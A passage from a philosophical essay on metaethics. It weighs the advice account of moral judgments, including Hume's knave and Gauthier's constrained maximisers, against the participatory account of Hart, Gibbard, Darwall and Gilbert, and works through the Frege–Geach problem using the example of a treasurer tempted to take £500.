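The comparison with triangles is the weakest part of Prichard's argument. People disagree about their obligations far more than about angles, and he can only reply that some of them are morally undeveloped or haven't thought carefully enough about the facts. If the treasurer sincerely comes to doubt that she ought to be honest, he advises her to get into a situation where the obligation arises, or to imagine one vividly, and then judge again. If she still sees no obligation, he has nothing more to offer. But one can reject his account of how people know their duties and still accept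 that showing an act is to someone's advantage doesn't show that it is their duty.

It is less clear what Prichard thought was beyond proof. The doubter in his paper sometimes asks whether his obligations are really obligatory, and sometimes whether there is really a reason to act as he has always thought he ought. Telling the treasurer that honesty will make her happy doesn't answer her if she is asking whether the theft is wrong, but it is quite a good answer if she already accepts that it is wrong and asks why she should care. Prichard's point therefore counts against the advice account as a theory of what moral judgments mean, but it counts much less against an advice theorist who only wants to explain why people have reason to comply.

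### Guilt, pity and the dead

People also feel differently about the two kinds of failing. If the treasurer bets her savings on a horse and loses, she will regret it, but if the horse wins she probably won't. If she takes the club's money and nobody ever finds out, her gamble has succeeded, yet she may feel guilty for years. Guilt may also drive her to confess and repay the money, whereas she owes nobody an apology for betting on the wrong horse.

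Onlookers tend to pity a man who has lost his own pension and to blame one who has lost other people's. The division isn't perfectly neat, since people also scold the reckless and blame a man who drinks himself out of a job, though much of that blame is on behalf of his children. P. F. Strawson and Stephen Darwall gave blame and related attitudes a central place in their accounts of morality.

An advice theorist might say that the feelings differ only because the victims differ. That would explain why guilt leads to apologies, but not why the treasurer feels guilty about a theft that she knows has served her well. Her guilt goes with the thought that she has done wrong. On the self-interest version of the advice account, that thought would mean that she has served herself badly, which she knows to be false.

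Moral judgments on the dead raise a further difficulty, since no one can advise a dead man. Hume discusses Nero, who had his mother Agrippina killed and whom people still detested long after his death. An advice theorist has a good reply to the simplest form of this objection. People also say that Napoleon should have stayed out of Russia, and although they can't be advising Napoleon, they may well be saying what would have been in his interests. So the dead are a problem for the claim that whoever makes a moral judgment is giving advice, but not for the claim that moral judgments are about the agent's interests.

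But Hume's contrast between Nero and Oedipus helps the objector. Oedipus killed his father without knowing who he was. Nero knew that he was killing his mother and knew the circumstances, and people who condemn him don't claim to have noticed a fact that he missed. It is natural to say that Napoleon misjudged the winter, or the Russians, but nobody needs to find a similar misjudgment in Nero before condemning him, or to check whether his reign went better after his mother's death. Hume concluded that moral judgments come from sentiment, but one can accept the contrast without accepting that conclusion.

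### Peace of mind and good policies

Hume replied to the knave by taking a wider view of self-interest. An honest man enjoys inward peace and can look back on his conduct with satisfaction, while the most successful knaves are "the greatest dupes", because they have given this up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Hume had already argued that kindness is no more opposed to self-interest than ambition or avarice is. Everyone spends his money on satisfying some passion, so a generous man loses no more than a miser, and he also gains other people's goodwill. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) reads the reply as a hedonistic argument that a life of modest wealth and a cultivated mind is more pleasant and more secure than the knave's, and judges it incomplete.

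Suppose guilt would be as bad for the treasurer as losing a sum *g*. Her expected gain is then 500 − 5,500*p* − *g*, and at a 1% risk she gains from the theft only if *g* is below £445. Many people's *g* would be well above that. But a treasurer with no conscience has a *g* of zero, so on this account the theft is wrong for a sensitive treasurer and all right for a callous one. Most people would judge the callous one more harshly. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume fully answers the knave. Hume expected that a man whose heart didn't rebel at villainy would behave accordingly.

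The reply is also circular if it is meant to explain what "wrong" means. If "wrong" meant "bad for me", the treasurer would have to know how guilty she would feel about taking the money before she could tell whether taking it was wrong. But how guilty she would feel depends on whether she thinks it is wrong.

An advice theorist can avoid this objection by saying that injustice makes a person's life worse whether or not she feels it. Glaucon wanted a similar account from Socrates when he asked what justice does inside the soul. On this view, Gyges and the callous treasurer both harm themselves. Wrong acts are then imprudent even in the hardest cases, but only because the theorist has counted them as bad for the agent on the ground that they are wrong. The friend can no longer work out that the theft is wrong by considering the treasurer's interests. Railton's definition doesn't help either,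 because a callous treasurer who knew everything might still want herself to want the money.

Another reply is that moral judgments assess policies rather than single acts. People are bad at estimating risks, particularly when they want the money. Suppose the treasurer steals £500 whenever she thinks the risk is 1%, but the risk on those occasions is really 10% on average. She then loses an average of £50 per theft (500 − 5,500 × 0.1 = −50). She would do better never to steal, and "that would be wrong" might be a convenient way of telling her so.

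This is sensible advice for most people, and it may explain why parents teach honesty without exceptions. But the treasurer's policy loses money only because she misjudges the risk. If she can see the auditors' diary and estimates the risk correctly, the knave's policy of "steal when it's safe" is better. Again the theorist has to say that theft is wrong only for people who are bad at it. There is also an old puzzle about why someone who has adopted a policy for its results should follow it when she knows that breaking it would have better ones.

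### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, describes two ways philosophers can respond to someone who asks "Why be moral?" They can deny that morality has to answer to his interests, as Prichard did, or try to show that it does answer to them. Gauthier (1986) takes the second approach in *Morals by agreement*. Moore points out its appeal in a discussion of Gauthier's book. Self-interest is an unproblematic motive, so if moral rules further our interests, their authority is easy to explain.

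Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever she expects to serve her best. A constrained maximiser is prepared to do her part in a fair joint plan, even when she could gain by backing out, as long as she expects to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. Her expectation depends on how likely she thinks the others are to do their part, so she doesn't cooperate with people she expects to cheat her.

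The test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people independently choose whether to cooperate. Someone who exploits a cooperative partner gets 1, and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets *u''*, and if neither does, each gets *u'*, where 0 < *u'* < *u''* < 1. Each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, because 1 > *u''* and *u'* > 0. Two straightforward maximisers therefore get *u'* each, though both would prefer *u''*.

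Constrained maximisers can get *u''* if they recognise one another. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they are like but sometimes get it wrong. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. (This *p* is not the chance that someone catches the treasurer.) Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognise him but he recognises her and exploits her. In every other meeting, neither side cooperates.

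A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r* and a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r*, so she can expect

*r*[*pu''* + (1 − *p*)*u'*] + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*u'* = *u'* + *rp*(*u''* − *u'*) − (1 − *r*)*qu'*.

A straightforward maximiser gets more than *u'* only when he exploits someone, so he can expect

*r*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*u'*] + (1 − *r*)*u'* = *u'* + *rq*(1 − *u'*).

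The first is larger than the second when

*rp*(*u''* − *u'*) > *rq*(1 − *u'*) + (1 − *r*)*qu'*,

and dividing both sides by *rq*(*u''* − *u'*) gives

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u'*)/(*u''* − *u'*) + (1 − *r*)*u'*/[*r*(*u''* − *u'*)].

The first term on the right compares what a person gains by exploiting someone with what she gains by cooperating. The second term reflects what constrained maximisers lose when the others exploit them, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

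If *u'* is 1/3, *u''* is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers, the two terms are 2 and 1. A constrained maximiser therefore does better than a straightforward one if two constrained maximisers who meet are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as one of them is to be exploited by a straightforward maximiser she meets. With *p* at 60% and *q* at 10%, a constrained maximiser can expect about 0.42 and a straightforward one about 0.37. If *q* rises to 30%, the figures are 0.38 and 0.43, so the straightforward maximiser does better. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, the threshold for *p*/*q* rises from 3 to 11.

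This is a better answer to the Fool than Hobbes gave. Gauthier needs to claim only that people who can sense that someone is a cheat will keep her out of profitable arrangements, not that cheats always come to a bad end. The treasurer's chance of getting the job may depend on her being the sort of person who wouldn't take the money.

The treasurer already has the job, though, and the members have already trusted her with the account. MacIntosh (1989) raises this difficulty in *Two Gauthiers?*. The reasoning that supports becoming a constrained maximiser also supports ceasing to be one, if she can, once the disposition has got other people to cooperate, as when she chooses second. Gauthier might answer that the disposition must be permanent or nobody would trust it. MacIntosh grants that people would have good reason to want such a disposition. But if it works like a habit or a hypnotist's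 command, forcing the treasurer to be honest when she would rather not be, she hasn't chosen honesty rationally or freely. If it is a new preference for cooperating with others who share it, she is doing what she most wants, and nothing constrains her. MacIntosh thinks the second reading fits most of Gauthier's claims better.

McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, takes Gauthier to be defending the disposition by its expected utility in advance, not claiming that each honest act actually benefits the agent. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argues that it still fails to show that constrained maximisation is a rational strategy. In his view, the argument applies only to one person joining a population whose members follow fixed rules rather than choosing rationally. If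 everyone were choosing a strategy at once, nobody could take *r* as given.

Even if Gauthier can meet these criticisms, he doesn't give the advice account the support it needs, because he accepts that an act can be both wrong and profitable. In the passages that MacIntosh quotes, Gauthier says that duty overrides advantage, and that a constrained maximiser may have to do something that leaves her worse off than if she had never entered into cooperation. As Mintoff reads him, what people morally ought to do is what they would agree to if they bargained rationally, with perfect information, from a fair enough starting point. He uses self-interest to explain why they should keep to the agreement. Gauthier also expects society to train people to feel guilty when they act as straightforward maximisers, which would be odd if they had only made a mistake about their own interests.

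The formula would give strange results as a test of wrongness, because people don't usually think that being good at lying makes it permissible to steal. A treasurer with an unreadable face has more chances to exploit people, and they have fewer chances to exclude her, so the better she is at lying, the less likely it is that honesty serves her interests.

### Aims in place of interests

The remaining reply is that advice needn't be about the agent's interests. If the treasurer cares about the club, taking the money goes against something she wants, even when she is very likely to get away with it. Her friend can tell her so without claiming that honesty will make her richer. This reply answers the cases of Gyges and the knave if they care about the people they cheat.

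But one can restate the objection in terms of aims. Suppose the treasurer stops caring about the club. Taking the £500 would then suit her aims as well as her interests, but it would still be wrong. One could reply that she still cares about the club deep down, but some people may not, and the objection would still apply to them.

An advice theorist could deny this and say that the theft isn't wrong once the risk is low enough and the treasurer callous enough. That position is consistent, but it is hard to defend as an account of what people mean by "wrong", since they would have to be mistaken about the plainest cases. It amounts to a proposal that people should use the word differently, and they would need a reason to accept it.

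The versions of the advice account that survive this objection lose part of the account's appeal. Smith can call the theft wrong whatever the treasurer wants, but only if all fully rational people would agree. Finlay can call it wrong relative to the good of the club, but if the treasurer doesn't care about the club, the friend who says so isn't advising her about her own aims. Hobbes and Gauthier give her reasons to be honest, but those reasons depend on how well other people can detect dishonesty in her.

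On Foot's view, the friend can still call the theft wrong whatever the odds. But if the treasurer doesn't care about the club or honesty, he has to admit that he hasn't given her a reason to leave the money alone.

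## Moral judgments as commitment to a shared norm

When the treasurer's friend says that taking the £500 would be wrong, he may have no opinion about what would be good for her. On the participatory account, he is holding her to a rule that he accepts and believes she lives under too. Philosophers developed this account over several decades, and one of its main ideas comes from the philosophy of law.

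### Rules from the inside

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguished a group's rules from its habits. If townspeople who tend to shop on Saturdays had a rule about it, they would criticise anyone who shopped on Tuesdays instead, and they would consider breaking the rule a good enough reason for the criticism. At least some of them would also regard Saturday shopping as a standard for everyone in the town, including themselves. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view.

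H. L. A. Hart used traffic lights to explain the difference between observing that people follow a rule and accepting the rule oneself. Someone who has watched a junction long enough can predict that cars will stop when the light turns red, just as he can predict rain from clouds. He may also notice that drivers who don't stop tend to suffer for it. But the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and to complain about anyone who doesn't, and the observer could predict all their movements without understanding this.

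Hart also denied that the threat of bad consequences amounts to an obligation. A man who hands his money to a gunman was obliged to hand it over, but he had no obligation to. A man who has an obligation to report for military service still has it even if he reasonably believes that nobody will ever catch him.

People who take the internal point of view judge themselves and others by a rule, and they can do this without feeling specially bound by it or feeling much at all. They also accept rules for different reasons, some out of long-term self-interest, some because they care about other people and some because everyone else does. This is compatible with Hobbes and Gauthier, since self-interest may be why many people accept a norm against stealing. But someone who accepts the norm for that reason and then criticises a thief usually tells her that what she did is stealing, rather than that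 stealing is bad for her.

Hart thought that the law typically pressures people with threats, while moral pressure typically appeals to a respect for the rules that the speaker presumes the hearer shares. The latter is a fair description of what the friend does. In a postscript published in 1994, after his death, Hart conceded that his theory of when a group has a rule fits conventions but not moral convictions in general. But his description of what it is to use a rule doesn't depend on that theory.

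### One of us

Hart described what the members of a group do. Wilfrid Sellars, writing at about the same time, tried to describe what a member is thinking when he judges that somebody ought to do something.

Suppose the treasurer and the bookkeeper each think "I shall have that £500". They are rivals, but they don't contradict each other, because each has decided only what she herself will do. If the treasurer instead thinks "We shall leave the club's money alone" and the bookkeeper thinks "We shall take it when we can", they give opposite answers to the same question. Sellars held that a moral "ought" expresses an intention of this "we" form, which a person has as one of us. The intention still belongs to one person, who can form it without first checking that the others agree.

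In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), Sellars used the same idea to explain what it means to recognise someone as a person. He held that it means thinking of oneself and them as members of one community, and so having thoughts about what any of us shall do, or not do, in given circumstances. He allowed the community to include dolphins and Martians. On this view, recognising the treasurer as a person already involves including her in the "we", whether or not she has joined any group.

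Wilk (2019), in *Metaethics for Neo-Pragmatists*, a dissertation that draws on later philosophers in Sellars's tradition, suggests that moral talk helps groups repair the practices by which they coordinate everything else. Without it, a dispute over those practices might end with the strongest member getting his way, the group splitting up, or individuals ceasing to cooperate. Wilk also distinguishes the moral "ought" from the prudential one by the rules for using it, which include rules about who has the authority to make a claim. Wilk's account of the purpose of moral talk is a hypothesis, and an advice theorist could accept it and say that good advice also keeps groups together.

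### Norms for guilt and anger

Allan Gibbard worked out the most detailed version of the account in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He held that to call something rational, whether an act or a feeling, is roughly to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. He then took up John Stuart Mill's idea that people don't call an act wrong unless they mean that someone ought to be punished for it, if only by his own conscience. Gibbard replaced punishment with guilt and anger. He first proposed that an act is wrong if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent her for it.

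The proposal needed a correction, because people sometimes have a good excuse for doing wrong. Suppose a new medicine had left the treasurer badly confused when she took the money. Taking it would still have been wrong, but nobody should be angry with her. In the corrected version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an act is wrong if it violates standards that someone would be at least provisionally blameworthy for breaching intentionally or carelessly in a normal state of mind.

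So when the friend says that taking the money would be wrong, he expresses his acceptance of norms under which, if the treasurer takes it without an excuse, she should feel guilty and others are entitled to be angry with her. He can accept these norms without being angry himself, for instance because he is too fond of her.

Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being in its grip. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and many obeyed. Gibbard thought that the volunteers who obeyed accepted a norm against hurting the innocent and considered it more important than being cooperative, but were in the grip of a norm of doing what the person in charge asks. One can tell which norm people accept partly from what they are prepared to defend in free discussion. Gibbard also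 observed that a person who makes a normative claim in earnest both displays his state of mind and presses his hearers to share it.

How much commitment a speaker expresses may depend on whether he says "must" or "ought". In *Weak and strong necessity modals*, Silk (2022) argues that "must" applies a requirement to the situation as it actually is, while "ought" leaves open whether the relevant norms settle the matter. A person can therefore say "You ought to" to convey what some body of norms recommends without fully committing to it. Gibbard, replying to Silk in the same volume, agrees that people sometimes use "ought" in this weaker way, but denies that they always do. He imagines Sartre's young man, who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Resistance, asking a friend what he ought to do. If the friend says firmly, "You ought to join up!", he has settled the question,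 and he can't then add just as firmly that the young man ought to stay with his mother.

Gibbard later changed his account of the speaker's state of mind. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he spoke of plans instead of norms, and he now prefers to speak of what a person requires, permits or forbids. To believe that the treasurer must leave the money alone is to require oneself to leave it alone, for the hypothetical case of being in exactly her position. Some philosophers find it implausible that people plan for being someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Ayers (2022) that brings the theory closer to Sellars's. On this proposal, the friend decides that the treasurer shall leave the money alone, much as the members of a group can decide things for one another.

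This account risks circularity. If permitting oneself an act is just believing that the act is permissible, Gibbard hasn't explained the belief. Seth Yalcin raised roughly this worry, and Gibbard answers that we can identify permitting and forbidding by what they do. A person deciding how to act forbids herself some options, permits herself others, and picks from those she has permitted. Ayer could have given the same kind of answer to the objection that approving of a thing is only believing it good, because a person who approves of something also tends to promote it.

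### What the speaker is committed to

For Gibbard, the friend is primarily expressing acceptance of a norm, not describing anything. David Copp thinks the friend does both. On his view, which he called "realist-expressivism" in a 2001 paper, someone who calls an act wrong states a belief, roughly that a justified moral standard forbids it, and also expresses commitment to that standard. In Copp's wider theory, a standard is justified if it belongs to the moral code that would best serve the society's needs, so the belief can be true or false regardless of the speaker's attitudes.

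Copp models moral judgments on words that convey an attitude along with a fact. In Frege's example, someone who calls a dog a "cur" says that it is a dog and shows contempt for it. If he feels no contempt, he has misused the word, but the animal is still a dog. Likewise, if the friend privately thinks that honesty is for fools, what he tells the treasurer may still be true, though he has misled her about his attitude.

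Being committed to the norm means accepting it, so the friend must be disposed to leave entrusted money alone, to criticise people who take it and to treat others' criticism as fair if he takes some himself. A person can have some of these dispositions without the others. A man who gives in to temptation, feels dreadful about it and admits that others are entitled to complain still accepts the norm. It is much more doubtful that someone accepts it if he criticises thieves but thinks it outrageous when anyone applies the norm to him, since he doesn't treat it as a standard for everyone.

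This helps explain the retort "You kept the raffle money last year." People make a similar retort to a smoker who advises them to quit, but the smoker's habit doesn't undermine his advice. It may even support it, since he can point to his own cough. The friend, however, has to deny that he kept the raffle money, find a difference between the cases or admit that he was wrong too.

### Resentment, advice and demands

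P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the main source for the idea that morality consists partly in holding people to account. If someone treads on my hand by accident, Strawson wrote, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt for me, but in the second case I will usually resent his ill will. Strawson contrasted such reactions, which are part of being in a relationship with someone, with an "objective" attitude, in which we see the other person as something to manage, treat or train. We may take the objective attitude to a small child or to someone suffering from a delusion. We can fear such a person, or even be fond of them, but we can't quite quarrel with them.

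People in different positions can have different participant attitudes. If the treasurer took the money, the club's members could resent it, an onlooker who had lost nothing could be indignant on their behalf, and the treasurer could feel guilty. Strawson thought these attitudes are connected. Someone who resented every injury to himself but never felt indignation for others, or guilt about what he did to them, would seem not to live in the same moral world as the rest of us.

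Stephen Darwall built on this in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him sympathise with your pain, so that he sees it as a bad thing he can stop. Or you might tell him to get off, as someone with the authority to demand it. The demand gives him a reason that the sympathy didn't, because he now owes it to you to move and is answerable to you if he doesn't.

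Darwall distinguishes advice from demands. An adviser points to existing reasons, and any authority he has comes from knowing more about them. A club treasurer who knows as much as her adviser can do without him. Making a demand requires standing, which is different from knowledge, so a stranger who knows all about the club's finances has no power to call a meeting about them. In Darwall's view, every member of the moral community has the standing to demand that people not do wrong, and each of us makes the same demand of ourselves.

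Darwall returned to the subject in a chapter on Gibbard in the collection that contains Silk's paper. On his account, when we blame someone we make a demand of her, presuppose the authority to make it and ask her to acknowledge that authority. Like all the attitudes that Strawson described, blame "comes with an RSVP", even when it is felt but not voiced. Darwall grants that hypocrisy can take away a person's standing to express blame, but holds that the blame may still be fitting. So if the friend did keep the raffle money, the treasurer can fairly object to his voicing blame, but she hasn't shown that taking the £500 would be all right.

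The same chapter gives another argument that wrongness depends on demands, not on how strongly moral reasons favour an act. Imagine that someone could do a great deal of good for others by making a terrible sacrifice. Two philosophers agree that it would be morally best for her to do it. One thinks she is required to, and the other thinks the sacrifice is so great that she is permitted to refuse. They may be unable to settle their disagreement, but neither seems confused about what the words mean. If "required" just meant "most favoured by moral reasons", the second would be contradicting himself. On Darwall's and Gibbard's view, they disagree about whether anyone could justifiably blame her for refusing.

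The view that moral judgments are advice faces a difficulty even if the advice is about morality and not the agent's interests. A friend might advise a treasurer to give all her savings to famine relief, and he might be right that it would be the best thing she could do. But he hasn't yet said that it would be wrong of her not to.

### Does the norm have to be shared already?

Margaret Gilbert thinks that Hart failed to explain what gives members of a group the standing to rebuke one another. Suppose everyone in a town personally regards Saturday shopping as a standard for all. This attitude explains why they disapprove of a woman who shops on Tuesdays, but not why she owes them any explanation. In *Social Rules* (1999), Gilbert proposed that a group has a rule when its members are jointly committed to upholding it as a body.

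Margaret Gilbert's favourite example of a joint commitment is two people out for a walk together. If one of them strides ahead without a word, the other can properly call after him, although she couldn't complain if he were a stranger who happened to be walking beside her. They created the commitment when each showed that they were ready to walk together and each knew that the other was ready. Neither can cancel it alone. Each owes it to the other to keep to it, and this gives the other the standing to complain.

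Gibbard's speaker accepts a norm and presses it on others, who may never have thought about it, whereas Gilbert holds that people must already share the norm jointly before anyone can invoke it in a complaint. Sellars comes between them, because his speaker forms an intention on behalf of "us" but doesn't need the others to have formed it too. Copp requires no prior agreement on the particular standard, provided that it would serve the society's needs.

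Gilbert's theory fits the treasurer well in one respect. She took on the job in a club whose members know they rely on one another, and if she takes the money, the members have a complaint that the neighbours don't. But joint commitment is not the same as morality, and Gilbert doesn't think it is. Two burglars who have agreed to rob a house are jointly committed to robbing it. If one of them stays in bed, the other can demand an explanation, as the abandoned walker can, but staying in bed wasn't wrong. To turn Gilbert's theory into a theory of moral judgments, one would have to specify which joint commitments are moral.

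Gilbert and Darwall disagree about whether joint commitment or the authority to make demands comes first. Gilbert argues in *Rights and Demands* (2018) that joint commitment gives people the standing to demand an act as their due, and she doubts that morality alone can give them that standing. Darwall replies that people couldn't commit themselves jointly unless they already recognised each other's authority to enter into agreements. On Gilbert's view, then, "we" is a group that people have to form, while on Darwall's they belong to it simply by being able to hold themselves and others to account.

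### The theft that pays

On the participatory account, a theft can be judged wrong even if it serves the treasurer's interests. When the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 1%, the friend does not need to retract the judgment, because the norm forbids taking money entrusted to you, whatever the odds of getting caught. The same goes for Gyges and his ring. The treasurer's guilt about a theft that went perfectly also makes sense if, as Gibbard proposes, to think an act wrong is to accept norms that call for guilt over it.

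A person can condemn Nero without addressing him. They can accept norms that warrant anger at him, and feel that anger, even though it is nearly two thousand years too late to act on it.

It is less clear whether the treasurer has a reason to leave the money alone. Darwall thinks that blame commits people to saying that she does. In his view, no one can coherently blame a person while accepting that she had sufficient reason to do what she did, because sufficient reason would justify her and leave nothing to blame her for. So the friend who thinks that theft would be wrong must also think that the treasurer has conclusive reason not to steal.

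Howard Nye, writing in the same volume as Silk, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Feeling obligated to do something partly consists in being motivated to do it, so if it is fitting to feel obligated, it is fitting to be motivated. He argues that whatever makes it fitting to be motivated to do something is a reason to do it. Moral reasons may favour getting oneself shot to save a slightly younger stranger from drowning without requiring it. But if an act is required, Nye thinks the reasons for doing it outweigh the reasons against it.

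Foot and Williams would both resist this, because they thought that people can behave badly without having any reason to behave otherwise. Even if Darwall is right about blame, he has shown only what people who blame the treasurer presuppose, and they could be mistaken. Nye's argument is more ambitious, but someone who agrees with Foot can deny that it is unfitting for a callous treasurer to feel no obligation. The participatory account explains why "wrong" still applies to the profitable theft, but it doesn't by itself give the treasurer a reason she would recognise.

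### If stealing is wrong

The most technical objection to the participatory account is the Frege–Geach problem, which came up earlier with the treasurer and her bookkeeper. The standard example involves a brother:

1. If stealing is wrong, getting your brother to steal is wrong.
2. Stealing is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to steal is wrong.

Someone who asserts only line 1 may have no objection to stealing, so "stealing is wrong" can't simply mean the commitment that a speaker expresses with line 2. If it did, the argument would depend on using the phrase in two different senses.

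Ordinary descriptions avoid the problem because what they describe stays the same whether or not anyone asserts it. Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, gives the example "If the cat is on Matt, he'll get hives." The speaker doesn't claim that the cat is on Matt, but the words still pick out the same state of affairs. A theorist who starts from what speakers express has to find something that likewise stays the same when a sentence isn't asserted. Commands offer only limited help. They can follow an "if" clause, as in "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one", but they can't go inside the "if" clause, as "stealing is wrong" can.

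It isn't enough to reply that "stealing is wrong" can be true in the deflationary sense, so that the usual logic of true and false sentences applies to it. James Dreier invented the word "hiyo" to show why. Suppose people say "Bob is hiyo" to greet Bob. We can stipulate that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. But we still don't know what someone means by "If Bob is hiyo, he's in Princeton", because we know only how to use "Bob is hiyo" as a greeting.

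Simon Blackburn suggested in 1984 that conditionals express attitudes to combinations of attitudes. On this proposal, someone who asserts line 1 disapproves of disapproving of stealing without also disapproving of getting one's brother to steal. If he then disapproves of stealing but not of getting his brother to do it, he has the combination he disapproves of, and Blackburn calls his sensibility "fractured". But a person can be in this state without making a logical mistake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* explains, critics think Blackburn has mistaken being at odds with oneself for contradicting oneself. On his proposal, "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing without disapproving of getting your brother to steal" expresses the same attitude as line 1. Yet if this sentence replaces line 1, the conclusion no longer follows, since it might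 be wrong to have that combination of attitudes merely because it upsets your mother.

According to Sinnott-Armstrong's *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, Gibbard also saw that his simple analysis didn't cover complex sentences. His solution is to ask which systems of norms each sentence rules out. Suppose we care only about stealing and getting one's brother to steal, and say that a system of norms "forbids" an act if it calls for guilt and anger over it. A system can then forbid both acts (A), only stealing (B), only getting one's brother to steal (C) or neither (D).

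| System | Stealing | Getting your brother to steal | Line 1 | Line 2 | Lines 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forbidden | forbidden | left in | left in | left in |
| B | forbidden | permitted | ruled out | left in | ruled out |
| C | permitted | forbidden | left in | ruled out | ruled out |
| D | permitted | permitted | left in | ruled out | ruled out |

Line 1 rules out only system B, which forbids stealing but allows getting one's brother to steal. Line 2 rules out C and D. The argument is valid because anyone who accepts both lines is left with only A, which forbids getting one's brother to steal, and so can't deny line 3 without ruling out every system.

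"Stealing is wrong" also means the same thing in both lines, because in each it stands for the set of systems that forbid stealing, A and B. In line 2, the speaker accepts that set and rules out the rest. In line 1, he uses it to build a larger set, which contains every system that either permits stealing or forbids getting one's brother to steal. The cheerful thief can accept line 1 because he accepts D, which is in the larger set.

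To deal with facts, Gibbard pairs each system of norms with a way the world might be. Suppose that one system forbids taking money unless its owner owes it to you, that another permits taking whatever you like, and that the club either owes the treasurer £500 or owes her nothing. That makes four pairs. "It would be wrong for her to take the £500" rules out every pair except the strict system with a club that owes her nothing. "If the club owes her nothing, it would be wrong for her to take it" rules out only the permissive system with a club that owes her nothing. A friend who accepts the strict system but hasn't seen the accounts can therefore accept the conditional without knowing whether taking the money would be wrong. When the treasurer says that the club has owed her £500 since the spring, she is trying to change the friend's view of the facts without changing his norms.

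This formal apparatus may not be specific to Gibbard's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a moral realist could use the same pairs. For the realist, ruling out a system of norms would mean believing that it is false, and the table would be the same. Gibbard's theory is expressivist because it holds that accepting and ruling out norms are something other than beliefs about moral facts, and the table can't establish that claim.

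### The trouble with "not"

Nicholas Unwin (1999) and, later, Mark Schroeder pressed a problem about negation. There are three places to put "not" in the sentence "Jack thinks that stealing is wrong":

1. Jack does not think that stealing is wrong.
2. Jack thinks that not stealing is wrong.
3. Jack thinks that stealing is not wrong.

If thinking that stealing is wrong is just disapproving of stealing, there are only two places to put a "not" in a description of Jack's attitude. Either Jack does not disapprove of stealing, or he disapproves of not stealing. Neither amounts to thinking that stealing is not wrong. He could fail to disapprove of stealing simply because he has never thought about it or can't make up his mind.

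In the table, "stealing is not wrong" rules out A and B and leaves C and D, while someone who is undecided hasn't ruled out any of them. So Gibbard can represent the difference, but he also has to say what state of mind leaves someone with C and D. It isn't enough for Jack to accept norms that don't forbid stealing, because somebody who accepts only norms about queueing and table manners does that too, without having concluded that stealing is all right. Gibbard's formal systems are complete, so they permit whatever they don't forbid, but real people's norms have gaps.

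Gibbard can answer that permitting is a distinct state, and that Jack permits stealing when he treats it as one of the options he may choose. Schroeder then asks why permitting an act should be inconsistent with forbidding it. Two beliefs are inconsistent when they can't both be true, but permitting and forbidding are two different attitudes to the same act. Schroeder complains that Gibbard assumes they clash without explaining why. Woods is less troubled, since people are familiar with attitudes that clash in this way, such as approving and disapproving of the same thing.

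To explain the clash further, a participatory theorist can add that someone who accepts a norm against stealing is disposed to criticise thieves and to think the criticism fair, while someone who thinks stealing is permissible is disposed to reject that criticism as unfair. A person with both attitudes would have nothing coherent to tell a thief. But this shows only that it would be hard to live with both attitudes. Critics found the same kind of inconsistency in Blackburn's theory and thought it too weak.

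Schroeder tried to do better in *Being For* (2008) by adding a part to the attitude. Suppose Jack's thought that stealing is wrong consists in being for blaming people for stealing. "Not" can now go in three places. Jack may not be for blaming people for stealing, he may be for blaming them for not stealing, or he may be for not blaming them for stealing. The last is the missing thought, that stealing is not wrong. It clashes with being for blaming people for stealing in the way two inconsistent beliefs clash, because nobody can both blame people for stealing and not blame them for it.

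The expressivist theory Schroeder develops has serious drawbacks. People also combine moral and ordinary claims, as in "Either stealing is wrong or the auditors are wasting their time." For such a sentence to express a single attitude, Schroeder has to treat ordinary beliefs the same way, so that to believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if grass is green. Negation then causes trouble for those beliefs too, so he has to give every sentence a pair of attitudes. He doubts that the theory extends to tenses or to words like "every" and "might". He set out to see how far expressivism could go and ended up fairly pessimistic about it.

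### Letting the belief do the logic

Copp can give a simpler explanation. If "stealing is wrong" expresses a belief about a standard as well as a commitment to it, the belief can explain why the argument is valid. Line 1 means that if a justified standard forbids stealing, one also forbids getting your brother to steal. Line 2 means that a justified standard forbids stealing, and line 3 follows as it would in an ordinary factual argument. "Not" also works normally. According to Johnson (2022), in *A Hybrid Theory of Ethical Thought and Discourse*, philosophers are drawn to theories that combine belief and commitment because moral judgments look like beliefs, but people who sincerely make them also tend to be motivated to act on them.

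If line 3 expressed a commitment that lines 1 and 2 didn't, someone could accept the premises without having the commitment that the conclusion expresses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simplest solution is for "wrong" to express the same attitude to the same thing wherever it occurs. Slurs seem to work this way. A man who says "If that cur is outside, I'm staying in" shows his contempt even though he doesn't say that the dog is there. By analogy, someone who asserts line 1 would express a general commitment to doing what justified moral standards require, but not yet a commitment against stealing. The cheerful thief is a more awkward case for this version, because he shouldn't use the word "wrong" unless he has some such general commitment.

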